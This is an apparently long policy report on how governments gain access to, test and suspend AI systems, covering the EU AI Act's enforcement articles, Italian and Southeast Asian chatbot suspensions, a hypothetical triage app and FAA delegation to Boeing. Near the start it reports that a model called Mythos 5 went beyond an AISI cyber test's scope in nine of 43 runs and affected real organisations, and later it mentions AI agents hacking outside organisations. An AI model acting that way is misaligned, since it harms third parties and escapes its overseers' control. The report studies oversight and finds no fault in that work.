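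The White House's security argument is a serious one. A model that finds weaknesses in software is most dangerous before the software's owners have fixed them, and each additional organisation with early access is another possible source of leaks. Geoffrey Irving, whom Butcher describes as a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the AI companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Testing carries risks too. In nine of 43 runs of an AISI cyber evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

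These arguments support conditions and short delays better than they support exclusion. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so a review that gives only US agencies a head start leaves British systems exposed for longer. Irving's warning was also about the companies' own security, which would be just as weak if AISI never saw a model. The accident during AISI's test is a good reason to demand a safer test environment, which AISI could build.

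Companies also have commercial reasons to refuse. Even limited access can reveal how a developer built its model, and a leak before launch would help its competitors. Testing takes time, and a delay of a few weeks puts a company at a disadvantage when rivals release new models every month or two. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like AISI, and a company that gives one of them access will find it harder to refuse the rest. The company could reasonably ask each body to prove that it can keep what it learns secret. A ministry with four specialists and ordinary office computers might be unable to, and refusing it for that reason would not show bad faith.

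### How the AI Act compels access

The AI Act gives the Commission powers over general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. According to 高, the Commission can obtain documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and get access to it where necessary (Article 92), order a fault to be corrected (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101).

The Commission would normally start by using Article 91 to ask the company for technical documents or answers to specific questions. If the company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. At this stage, officials see only what the company has written about its model.

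Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to determine whether the company is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission can request access through a programming interface (a way for software to query the model) or by other technical means, including source code. The article does not mention model weights, so a company that had offered an interface could dispute a demand for full white-box access.

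Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts, including members of the Scientific Panel, to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. The AI Office, which has few evaluators, therefore need not run the evaluation itself. Private evaluators normally need the vendor's invitation, but these experts get their right of access from the Commission's decision.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million ($17 million), whichever is higher, both for denying access and for answering an information request misleadingly. The fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The penalty for misleading answers may be more useful, because a company that wants to stay in the EU is more likely to give an incomplete answer than to refuse outright.

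### The AI Office's first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. Each was titled "Simple request for information". He describes the office's approach up to then as very cooperative. He also reports that the office has filled one of its long-standing vacancies with a lead scientific adviser to support model evaluations.

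Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to some developers of the most advanced models, but she did not name them. The Commission asked how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations and how they monitored a model's use after release. It left out some developers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. It separately asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules.

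In October, Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received them after incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organisations, and that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. These requests may be the August letters, which covered nearly the same subjects, or a later round.

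The companies' replies are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the legal power produced anything that the voluntary disclosures had not. The known requests are all for information, so they can show only whether a company will reply. It is still unknown whether a company will open its model to officials who insist on it under Article 92.

### Incidents the regulator does not hear about

A regulator's right to ask questions is of little use if it does not know what to ask about. Benifei complained that Brussels learned of OpenAI's July incident from a company blog post. That may be too simple, because Euractiv has also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the incident under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if the formal notice came after the post, or if it reached the AI Office but not Parliament.

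The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it does not make clear how serious an incident has to be. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report on the July incident but may not require one on future incidents. A later case supports his concern. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

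The limits of the powers over models are also unclear. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. But that is hard to reconcile with the Act's exemption for pre-release testing, and lawyers dispute whether it covers the summer's incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A company with good lawyers could contest that question for months before granting access.

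Another gap could affect models such as Mythos 5.1. 高 explains that the Act covers foreign companies that offer AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output that organisations there use. A model that Anthropic offers only to US organisations may meet neither condition, so the AI Office might have no right to examine it, even though someone could use it to attack a European hospital.

### A legal right without weights, staff or computers

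The frontier models that most concern the AI Office run mainly on computers outside the EU, and the engineers who understand them work mainly in the United States. Commission officials cannot enter a data centre in Texas and copy a model's weights. Foreign companies have to appoint a representative in the EU whom the Commission can contact, but the representative is unlikely to have a copy of the model.

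In practice, the company would have to give officials access to the model through an interface or at its premises. Either way, it controls which version they see. Officials could partly check this by sending the same questions through an ordinary customer's account and comparing the answers. Large differences would need an explanation, but small ones would prove little because a model's answers vary between attempts.

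How useful the legal right is depends on who is refusing. It probably helps a lot against a reluctant company, which would face a known penalty for refusing and the same penalty for giving false answers. It may also help against informal pressure from the company's government. If Britain had had a law like Article 92 in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could have told the White House that withholding a model on sale in Britain would expose them to a fine. They could not have made that argument about Mythos 5.1 if the British law, like the EU's, covered only models with some connection to the local market.

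The right is much less useful against a formal export ban. A company that has to break either American or European law will most likely obey the government that can prosecute its executives and control its data centres. It may also withdraw the product, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Fable in June. The foreign regulator can still fine the company for what it did while the model was on sale, but that would not give the regulator any test results.

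### What a large market adds

A fine based on worldwide turnover is a weaker threat in a country that the company is more willing to leave. Suppose a vendor has an annual turnover of €20 billion, including €4 billion from the EU and €100 million from a small state that has copied the AI Act. The maximum fine is €600 million in both places. That is less than two months of the vendor's EU revenue, so the vendor has good reason to stay and grant access. In the small state it is six years of revenue, so the vendor might leave rather than risk the fine.

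The figures are invented, and the comparison leaves out several things. Leaving the market damages a company's reputation and alarms customers elsewhere. Access may also cost the company so little that it would rather grant it than argue, especially if the state only wants to send a few thousand queries. A small state is therefore more likely to succeed with modest demands than by threatening a large fine.

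It can also use its position as a customer. The health ministry in the triage example pays for the app, so it can require logs, notice of updates and a test account in the contract. This needs no new law or large market, although it works best before the ministry signs. It gives the ministry no leverage over a product that citizens download themselves.

A large market also has an advantage when the company's own government is the obstacle. An American vendor that stands to lose billions in Europe because of an American restriction has a reason to lobby Washington on the European regulator's behalf. In the British dispute, the known lobbying came from a minister. There is no public case yet of the EU using its market to obtain a model that the US government wanted to withhold, so this advantage remains theoretical.

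### Models that anyone can download

If a developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator can download them and test the model without anyone's permission. Neither the developer nor its government can withdraw this white-box access. In this respect, a regulator has better access to an open-weight Chinese model than AISI had to Mythos 5.1. The American review is also less of an obstacle here because it applies only to closed models, as TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports.

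The regulator still needs engineers and hardware, and it may lack the training data and the developer's internal test results. The product that people use may also behave differently from the published model, because a vendor can retrain the model and add instructions and filters. If the triage vendor had built its app on an open-weight model, the ministry could test that model thoroughly and still miss a fault that the vendor introduced.

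The bigger limitation is that the most capable models are closed. If open-weight models stay roughly half a year behind, as in AISI's cyber comparison, a state that lost all access to closed models could still test open-weight ones to estimate what closed models could do some months earlier. That estimate would be much better than none for planning defences, but it would not help the state decide whether a new closed model is safe to release.

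A regulator can also use open models to prepare for testing closed ones. It can write its tests in advance, try them on an open model and correct the mistakes, so that it doesn't waste time fixing them once a company grants access to a closed model.

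## Can a state suspend an AI system without understanding how it works?

Regulators have suspended several AI systems without examining the models behind them. This is easiest when the vendor has refused to answer a question or when anyone can see the harm. Regulators need more expertise to decide when a repaired system can go back into use, or whether to suspend one that hospitals need every day.

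### Three grounds for an order

A regulator can suspend a system because the vendor has not answered its questions or cooperated. Officials have to ask a question that the vendor is legally obliged to answer, set a deadline and read the reply, but they don't have to prove that the system is dangerous. However, officials with little expertise may accept a long and empty answer, and a government that wants to ban a foreign service for political reasons can abuse the power by calling any answer insufficient.

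A state can also suspend an AI system for harmful conduct that people can see from outside. If a chatbot produces sexual images of real women, an official needs some examples and a law that forbids them, but doesn't need to know how the system generates images. Harm that shows up only in statistics, such as a triage app's missed emergencies, takes more work to establish.

Suspending a system because of a technical finding about the model takes the most expertise. A regulator might conclude, for example, that a model could carry out a serious cyber-attack, although nobody has yet used it for one. There is no victim or footage to serve as evidence, so the whole case depends on the evaluation of the model. For the gravest risks, a technical finding may be the only useful ground for suspension, since waiting for visible harm would mean acting too late.

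### Five orders from 2023 to 2026

| System and state | Date of order | Legal ground | Evidence | Duration and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 30 March 2023 | EU data protection law (GDPR) | Press reports of a data leak; missing notices and age checks | About four weeks; OpenAI added notices, opt-outs and an age question |
| DeepSeek, Italy | 30 January 2025 | GDPR, including the duty to cooperate | The company's reply, its privacy policy and a check of app stores | No end date; the app left the stores but the website kept working |
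| Grok, Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | A 2020 regulation on electronic systems | Sexual deepfakes; a first look at Grok's settings | About three weeks; access returned on written promises |
| Grok, Malaysia | 11 January 2026 | Communications and Multimedia Act | Sexual deepfakes; two replies from X | 12 days; access returned after X confirmed new safeguards |
| Cruise robotaxis, California | 24 October 2023 | State rules on driverless vehicles | A crash and the company's account of it | Passenger permit still suspended in June 2024; Cruise grounded its whole fleet |

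None of these orders relied on an examination of a model's weights or code. In the ChatGPT case, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted before OpenAI had explained how the product worked. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and the Garante learned of it from the press. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records that the regulator first asked OpenAI on 4 April how ChatGPT worked. OpenAI answered on 19 May, three weeks after the service had returned.

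The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. It sent questions on 28 January 2025, received a reply the next day and issued its order the day after. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the companies behind DeepSeek replied that they had not entered the Italian market and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The Garante found that they had failed to explain how they processed data, had published their privacy policy only in English, and had no representative in the EU. An official could establish all of this by reading the companies' reply and website.

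Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, xAI's chatbot (Ng and Tarigan, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, 2026). Indonesia's communications ministry relied on a regulation that forbids electronic systems to contain or spread prohibited content (RRI, *Indonesia Stops Grok AI Over Obscene Content*, 2026). Its officials had concluded from an initial review that Grok lacked adequate settings to prevent pornography based on real photographs (Literasi Hukum, *Komdigi Temporarily Suspends Access to Grok on X*).

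Before blocking Grok, Malaysia's regulator, the MCMC, sent two notices demanding effective safeguards. The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026) quotes its objection that X's replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images and did not address the risks in the tool's design. This technical judgement was modest but sound, because users can report an image only after someone has made it. An official can understand that without knowing how the model produces images.

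### The Cruise crash footage

Cruise was a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco failed to recognise that a woman was trapped underneath it and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), according to NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties*. The next day Cruise met officials from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in California. Three weeks later the DMV suspended the company's permits, accusing it of failing to disclose at that meeting that the car had performed a "pullover maneuver". The DMV wrote in its order that the manoeuvre had increased the woman's risk of further injury and may have caused such injury.

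Cruise disputed this. A spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown officials the complete video several times at the meeting and later sent them a copy. The DMV stood by its order, and the California Highway Patrol agreed that Cruise had not initially shown the authorities the full video. The two sides may have been arguing partly about different things, since a company can play a full video without mentioning what the car does in the last few seconds, and officials concentrating on the collision may miss it.

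Whichever account is right, the California DMV had depended on Cruise to show it the footage. Officials needed their own copies of the footage and the car's movement records before the meeting. A traffic investigator could have interpreted both, and knowledge of the car's software would not have helped much. The DMV complained that the omission had made it harder to evaluate the vehicles' safety in time, and Cruise kept its permits for those three weeks.

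The omission also gave the DMV a simpler case. Its order did find that Cruise's vehicles might be unable to respond safely in incidents involving a pedestrian, but proving that about the whole fleet would have taken a lot of testing. It was easier to argue that Cruise had left something out of a meeting, although even this led to a dispute.

A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), controls permits to carry passengers. Its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions for providing incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000 in January 2024, according to CBT News, but eventually paid $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld information (Claims Journal, *GM's Self-Driving Cruise Unit To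 Pay $112K for Delaying Crash Report*, 2024). As a subsidiary of General Motors, Cruise could easily afford that. Losing its permits hurt the company far more, and within days it had grounded its driverless cars everywhere (Hull and Welch, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, 2023).

A regulator can also suspend only part of a system's operation. If a company's driverless cars kept entering closed freeway lanes, for example, the regulator could bar them from freeways but still allow them on city streets. Police officers could see what the cars had done without knowing why. However, a partial suspension takes more understanding than a total one, because the regulator has to judge that the fault won't cause harm where the system keeps running.

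### What an order acts on

An order to a company works best if the company has customers, staff or property in the country that it wants to keep. After the Garante's 2023 order, OpenAI itself blocked ChatGPT in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Ireland had similar success in August 2024, when its data protection authority asked the High Court to stop X from training Grok on EU users' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the next month, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Garante had little leverage over DeepSeek, which had no office outside China and denied that European law applied to it.

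App stores are easier to reach, because Apple and Google do business almost everywhere. But removing an app from a store only stops new downloads. DeepSeek had already removed its app from the Italian stores when the Garante issued its order, and people who had installed it could still use it. Anyone with a web browser could also still use the service.

The state can also order internet providers to block a service, if a law allows it. Longo explains in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that Italy has such a law for pirated content and illegal betting but had none for breaches of privacy. The Garante wrote to an association of smaller providers to point out DeepSeek's offence, but the providers blocked nothing. Even when a block is legal, users can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.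 It is also much harder for a provider to block one function of a large platform, such as Grok on X, than to block the whole website.

It is disputed whether the Garante's order against DeepSeek achieved anything beyond the app's disappearance. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes DeepSeek as "effectively excluded from the Italian market", which is hard to reconcile with a December 2025 decision by Italy's competition authority, the AGCM. The AGCM (2025) noted that people in Italy had been able to reach DeepSeek's chat page since November 2023. On 10 December, more than ten months after the Garante's order, AGCM officials asked the chatbot a question and got an answer. The AGCM then accepted DeepSeek's promise to show its terms in Italian to users with Italian internet addresses, although the Garante had forbidden the company to process these users' data.

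Public contracts give a ministry more direct control. It can tell hospitals to stop using the triage app on a given day without asking a court, an app store or an internet provider. The instruction doesn't apply to private clinics, or to patients who have installed the app on their own phones.

A state has the least control over model weights that people have already downloaded. The Garante's order named two DeepSeek companies, but a hospital running a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own servers would not need to send data to either of them. A state could forbid hospitals and businesses from using such a model and inspect them occasionally, but it has no realistic way to find every private copy.

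### The Rome judgment

Courts can undo a regulator's work years later. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million ($17 million) for the breaches it had found in the ChatGPT case. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. It held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland's data protection authority, which had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with the authority of that country.

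*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, argues that this could leave no regulator able to act on some breaches. The Irish authority may have no power over conduct that ended before the company came to Ireland, and DeepSeek could escape a dozen pending investigations by opening an EU office shortly before the first fine.

The judgment is less of a threat to suspensions than to fines. It did not concern the 2023 order, which had achieved its purpose long before. The Tribunale di Roma also noted that Article 66 of the GDPR still lets any national authority concerned take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. Italy could therefore probably still suspend a chatbot in an emergency, even if the vendor's European office is in Dublin.

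### Article 93 of the AI Act

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may now request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are binding in practice because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that only the Commission can use this power. Italy could therefore act against a triage app but would have to ask the Commission to act against the underlying model.

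Article 93 of the EU AI Act requires a technical finding for some measures but not for others. The Commission may request measures against a systemic risk only if its evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A request to withdraw the model must be "necessary and appropriate", but the article does not require an evaluation first. Read literally, the article would let the Commission demand a model's withdrawal because the provider had refused to let anyone evaluate it. The provider would argue that this was disproportionate. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) gives providers procedural rights from EU product law, including a chance to respond before the authority decides, except in urgent cases.

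The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission requests anything. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This avoids litigation, but the AI Office then has to judge whether the promised fix would work.

The Commission's letters of August and October 2026 asked companies only for information, which is a much earlier step, so Article 93 is probably still untested.

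### Deciding when to lift a suspension

Malaysia lifted its block on Grok after a meeting with X's representatives. "X has confirmed that the required security measures have been implemented," the MCMC stated, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The MCMC did not specify the measures, as The Jakarta Post (2026) noted. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reports that Indonesia restored access based on a letter in which X promised technical safeguards, limits on some features and a procedure for incidents. Both governments said they would keep checking and could act again, but they relied mainly on the company's word when they restored access.

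The regulators could first have had a few officials with ordinary accounts ask Grok several hundred times, in Malay, Indonesian and English, to undress people in photographs taken with the subjects' consent. This test would not have proved that the safeguards were complete, but it could have exposed a false assurance about them within a day or two.

A regulator can also set conditions that ordinary officials can check. Most of the Garante's nine conditions for ChatGPT were of this kind, such as a privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of one's data and an age question at registration. The hardest condition required a tool that let people have false statements about them corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible. ChatGPT came back before OpenAI had solved this problem. According to the Garante, OpenAI said it was still researching correction and offered a form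 and an email address.

The AGCM dealt with DeepSeek's false answers in much the same way. DeepSeek promised to add permanent warnings in Italian within 90 days and to reduce false answers by improving its training data and methods. The AGCM decided that the warnings alone were enough to meet its objections, so its decision did not depend on whether the model improved. That was reasonable for an authority whose complaint was about poor information. A health ministry could not settle for warnings, because they do not make bad medical advice any safer.

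Suppose the triage vendor reports that its app now recognises severe asthma. To check this, the ministry needs enough cases that the vendor has not seen. If an app makes no errors in *n* independent cases, its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that the app misses fewer than 2% of severe attacks, the ministry would need about 150 cases without a miss. With one miss, it would need about 240 in total. The calculation is of little use unless the cases also resemble those of real patients.

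The ministry should test mild cases too. A vendor could pass the asthma test by sending everyone with a cough to an emergency department, which would fill hospitals with people who don't need emergency care. Clinicians and a statistician could design this test without knowing how the vendor changed the model, but the ministry would need access to such experts, which is why lifting a suspension is harder for a weak regulator than imposing one. Aviation regulators also took much longer to clear the Boeing 737 MAX than to ground it.

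After a successful test, the ministry could let the app return in one district first and compare its advice with hospital admissions for a few weeks. This is slower than taking the vendor's word, and the vendor will complain about lost revenue, but it would limit the damage if the test had missed something.

### Suspending a system that hospitals depend on

Nobody's life depended on access to Grok in January 2026, but before suspending an AI system used in health care, the ministry has to ask what patients will do the day after.

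Suppose 10,000 people use the triage app each week, 300 of them have emergencies, and the app misses 60 of these. The alternative is a telephone line staffed by nurses, who miss 10% of the emergencies they hear about. But the line can take only 6,000 callers a week, and half of the people with emergencies who can't get through stay at home. The nurses would speak to 180 people with emergencies and miss 18. Of the 120 who couldn't get through, 60 would stay at home. Suspending the app would therefore raise the number of missed emergencies from 60 to 78 a week.

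With these invented figures, suspension saves lives only if the line can take more than 7,500 callers. A ministry could therefore be right about the app's fault and still do harm by suspending it. A partial suspension may be better. If most of the errors concern asthma, the ministry can require the app to pass every patient with breathing problems to a nurse and leave the rest of the service running. This keeps the number of calls manageable if the ministry is right about where the errors are.

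The telephone line has to be staffed with nurses before anything goes wrong. If the ministry closed the line when it bought the app, it has in effect given up its power to suspend the app. Keeping a smaller line open costs money every year and looks wasteful while the app works. The ministry can find out whether its fallback is good enough by switching the app off in one district for a day, at a quiet time of year, and counting the callers who don't get through.

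A second vendor's app can also serve as a fallback, but the ministry should check which model it uses. If both apps run on the same frontier model, a fault in that model or the loss of access to it would affect both.

### When the vendor or its government cuts off the service

A ministry that depends on a foreign app can also lose it without wanting to. The vendor may go bankrupt, drop an unprofitable product or leave a market whose rules it dislikes. The vendor's government may intervene, as the US government did in June 2026 when it imposed export controls, after which Anthropic pulled Mythos and Fable. Patients are then in the same position as after a suspension, but the ministry has not chosen the date.

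Exit terms in the contract can help if the vendor decides to end the service. The ministry can ask for at least six months' notice, a copy of patients' records in a format that other software can read, and help moving to a successor. It should also have the right to suspend the app for safety reasons without paying for the time it is off. Without that right, an official who is unsure about the app has a financial reason to leave it running.

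These terms help much less if the vendor is bankrupt, and a contract can't override an export ban. For better protection, the ministry could have the vendor deposit the weights and code with a third party inside the country, who would release them if the service stopped. Many vendors would refuse, and one that rents its model from a frontier company has no weights to deposit. The hospitals would also need hardware and engineers to run the copy, which would become outdated unless the vendor kept replacing it.

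An open-weight model on the ministry's own servers would be the hardest fallback for a foreign government to switch off. It may be less capable than the vendor's product, and the ministry would have to test it on local cases before relying on it. For a narrow task such as recognising emergencies among common complaints, a somewhat older model may be good enough. The ministry would then be responsible for the model's errors and would need people who could find and correct them.

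## What do aviation, car emissions and medicines show about keeping experts inside the regulator?

A ministry that lacks technical experts can outsource the checking, and the vendor's engineers are often the cheapest choice because they already know the product. US aviation oversight has relied on manufacturers' employees for decades. European governments left the emissions tests of new cars mostly to private companies that the manufacturers paid. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chose the most expensive option, which is to employ scientists who repeat companies' analyses of new medicines. Each arrangement has had serious failures, but a shortage of experts rarely explains them fully.

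### How Boeing employees certify Boeing aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of an American airliner before airlines can use it. Much of this work is confirming that parts and systems meet particular rules. The law allows delegated certification, in which the manufacturer's own employees do some of this work for the FAA. About 1,500 people did this at Boeing, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing paid and supervised these "authorized representatives", but they were supposed to act for the FAA.

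The FAA used to appoint such engineers individually, and each had a contact at the agency. Under the programme that replaced this system between 2005 and 2009, Boeing chose the engineers, and its managers passed their questions on to the FAA. The FAA's specialists had fewer enquiries to handle, but a worried engineer found it harder to reach them.

There is a good case for delegating certification work to manufacturers, because Boeing's engineers understand a new system before anyone at the FAA does and no agency could afford to check every part of an airliner. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, though many of the aircraft they flew were designed before the newer delegation programme existed.

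The FAA meant to delegate review of familiar, low-risk designs and keep its own staff for anything new or critical to safety, which works only if someone at the FAA can recognise what is new.

### How MCAS escaped review

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly push the nose down when it shouldn't. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

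The House committee's investigators reconstructed how the FAA missed the danger.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and finds the result "catastrophic" | Nobody hears of the result; federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds |
| June 2013 | Employees plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training; an authorized representative agrees | Early briefings contain little about MCAS |
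| March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that lets MCAS act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6 | Hours later, an official who does not know of the redesign lets Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| June 2016 | A representative raises concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, which colleagues do not resolve | Nobody hears of the concerns |
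| November 2016 to January 2017 | Boeing submits two safety analyses that cover MCAS | The FAA, which had kept the approval of both for itself, hands it to Boeing |

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. It had written 88 "issue papers" on features of the aircraft that needed special attention, but none on MCAS. During the project, Boeing's share of the certification work grew from 28 of 87 tasks to 79 of 91.

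Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA of the redesign, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded MCAS in flight tests. But the inspector general found in June 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the changes, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). Both accounts can be true, because a test pilot can see the software working while the engineers who review the safety analysis don't know it has changed. An international team of aviation authorities found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other.

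### Why the FAA missed it

The best-supported explanation is poor information. The international team believed that FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have asked for an issue paper, and that this would have exposed the stabiliser's ability to overpower the pilots' controls. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, similarly concluded in 2021 that the FAA had not completely understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*, reports from the same audit that the FAA relied on the manufacturer to say which changes were significant.

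Incentives help explain why the information was poor. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the representatives who responded had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. But the representatives could keep quiet without breaking any rules. The FAA's unfinished review after the Lion Air crash found no violations in the certification of MCAS, partly because nothing required Boeing to pass on the test pilot's result or its engineers' doubts. More FAA staff checking compliance with the same rules might therefore have missed the problem too.

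The FAA had too few people. Its Boeing office had 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, or roughly one engineer for every 60 representatives. Each Boeing aircraft programme had two technical staff, some of them new engineers with limited experience. The shortage made the FAA more dependent on Boeing's descriptions, and delegation probably increased that dependence. The international team warned that the FAA's engineers might have lacked the insight to assess the MAX because they had little involvement in it. Engineers who only read other people's safety analyses get little practice in noticing what is missing.

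FAA managers also sometimes sided with Boeing against their own experts. In February 2019, the FAA office overseeing Boeing refused to let the company remove a lightning protection feature from the 787's wings. Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without it and appealed. FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. Managers also overruled 18 FAA officials in a dispute about the 737 MAX's rudder cables. These cases show that hiring more specialists would not have been enough, though they do not explain MCAS, which the specialists never had a chance to reject. In the FAA's own survey of its safety staff, one employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff responded, so the survey may over-represent unhappy employees.

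The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, calls the outcome regulatory capture. Von Knebel also blames the crashes on self-certification, which Boeing had lobbied for, and on the FAA's growing dependence on manufacturers' fees. The argument about fees is weak because the FAA gets most of its money from taxes on tickets, freight and fuel.

The case for delegation depends on the firm's knowledge reaching the people who sign the findings, and at Boeing it often did not. The MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Boeing had earlier built a safer version for a military tanker, with at least two sensors and only one activation at a time. An inspector from outside the MAX team who knew the tanker could have asked why the airliner was different.

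### Boeing's powers since the crashes

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now approves Boeing's representatives individually, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must also examine the assumptions behind a new critical feature, including how pilots will react, before it can delegate the findings. This addresses the failure in the table fairly directly.

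The conflict of interest is harder to remove. An expert panel required by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate against representatives, but that managers could still influence those representatives' pay and position on layoff lists. The FAA was also slow to carry out other reforms. It accepted all 14 recommendations in the 2021 audit but set deadlines as late as the end of 2025 for some of them, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The OIG still lists two as open, including one to update the rule on how new technology is added to older designs, which was the central problem with the MAX.

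The FAA also took back the separate power to issue airworthiness certificates, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. According to Airways, each certificate covers one newly built aircraft and does not approve the design. Stricter checks on individual aircraft would not have prevented the two MCAS crashes, because both aircraft had the software Boeing intended them to have. Such checks are more useful against manufacturing faults, such as the one that let a panel blow off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024.

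The FAA renewed Boeing's general authority for three years from June 2025 (AviationPros, *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*). From 29 September 2025, Boeing and government inspectors took alternate weeks issuing airworthiness certificates for some aircraft (FAA, 2025). Boeing regained full authority to issue the certificates in July 2026, after it and the inspectors had reported similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

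This was a cheap and sensible way to compare a firm's inspectors with the regulator's. If Boeing's staff had regularly found far fewer faults, the FAA would have known something was wrong. But it was weaker than a back-check, in which a second inspector repeats part of the first one's work. The two groups inspected different aircraft, and Boeing's employees knew which weeks were theirs. Inspectors may become less careful when a trial ends, so the FAA would learn more by continuing to recheck a few aircraft at random.

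The FAA argues that its inspectors can now spend more time finding problems earlier in production. This is plausible, but a later OIG audit found weaknesses in that kind of oversight, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*. The FAA still does some direct checks. In November 2026, Boeing had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 production line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

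The regulator's own tests also need protection from company influence. Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA used simulators to measure pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. Boeing "inappropriately influenced" those tests, according to Senate Commerce Committee staff.

### Volkswagen and the road test

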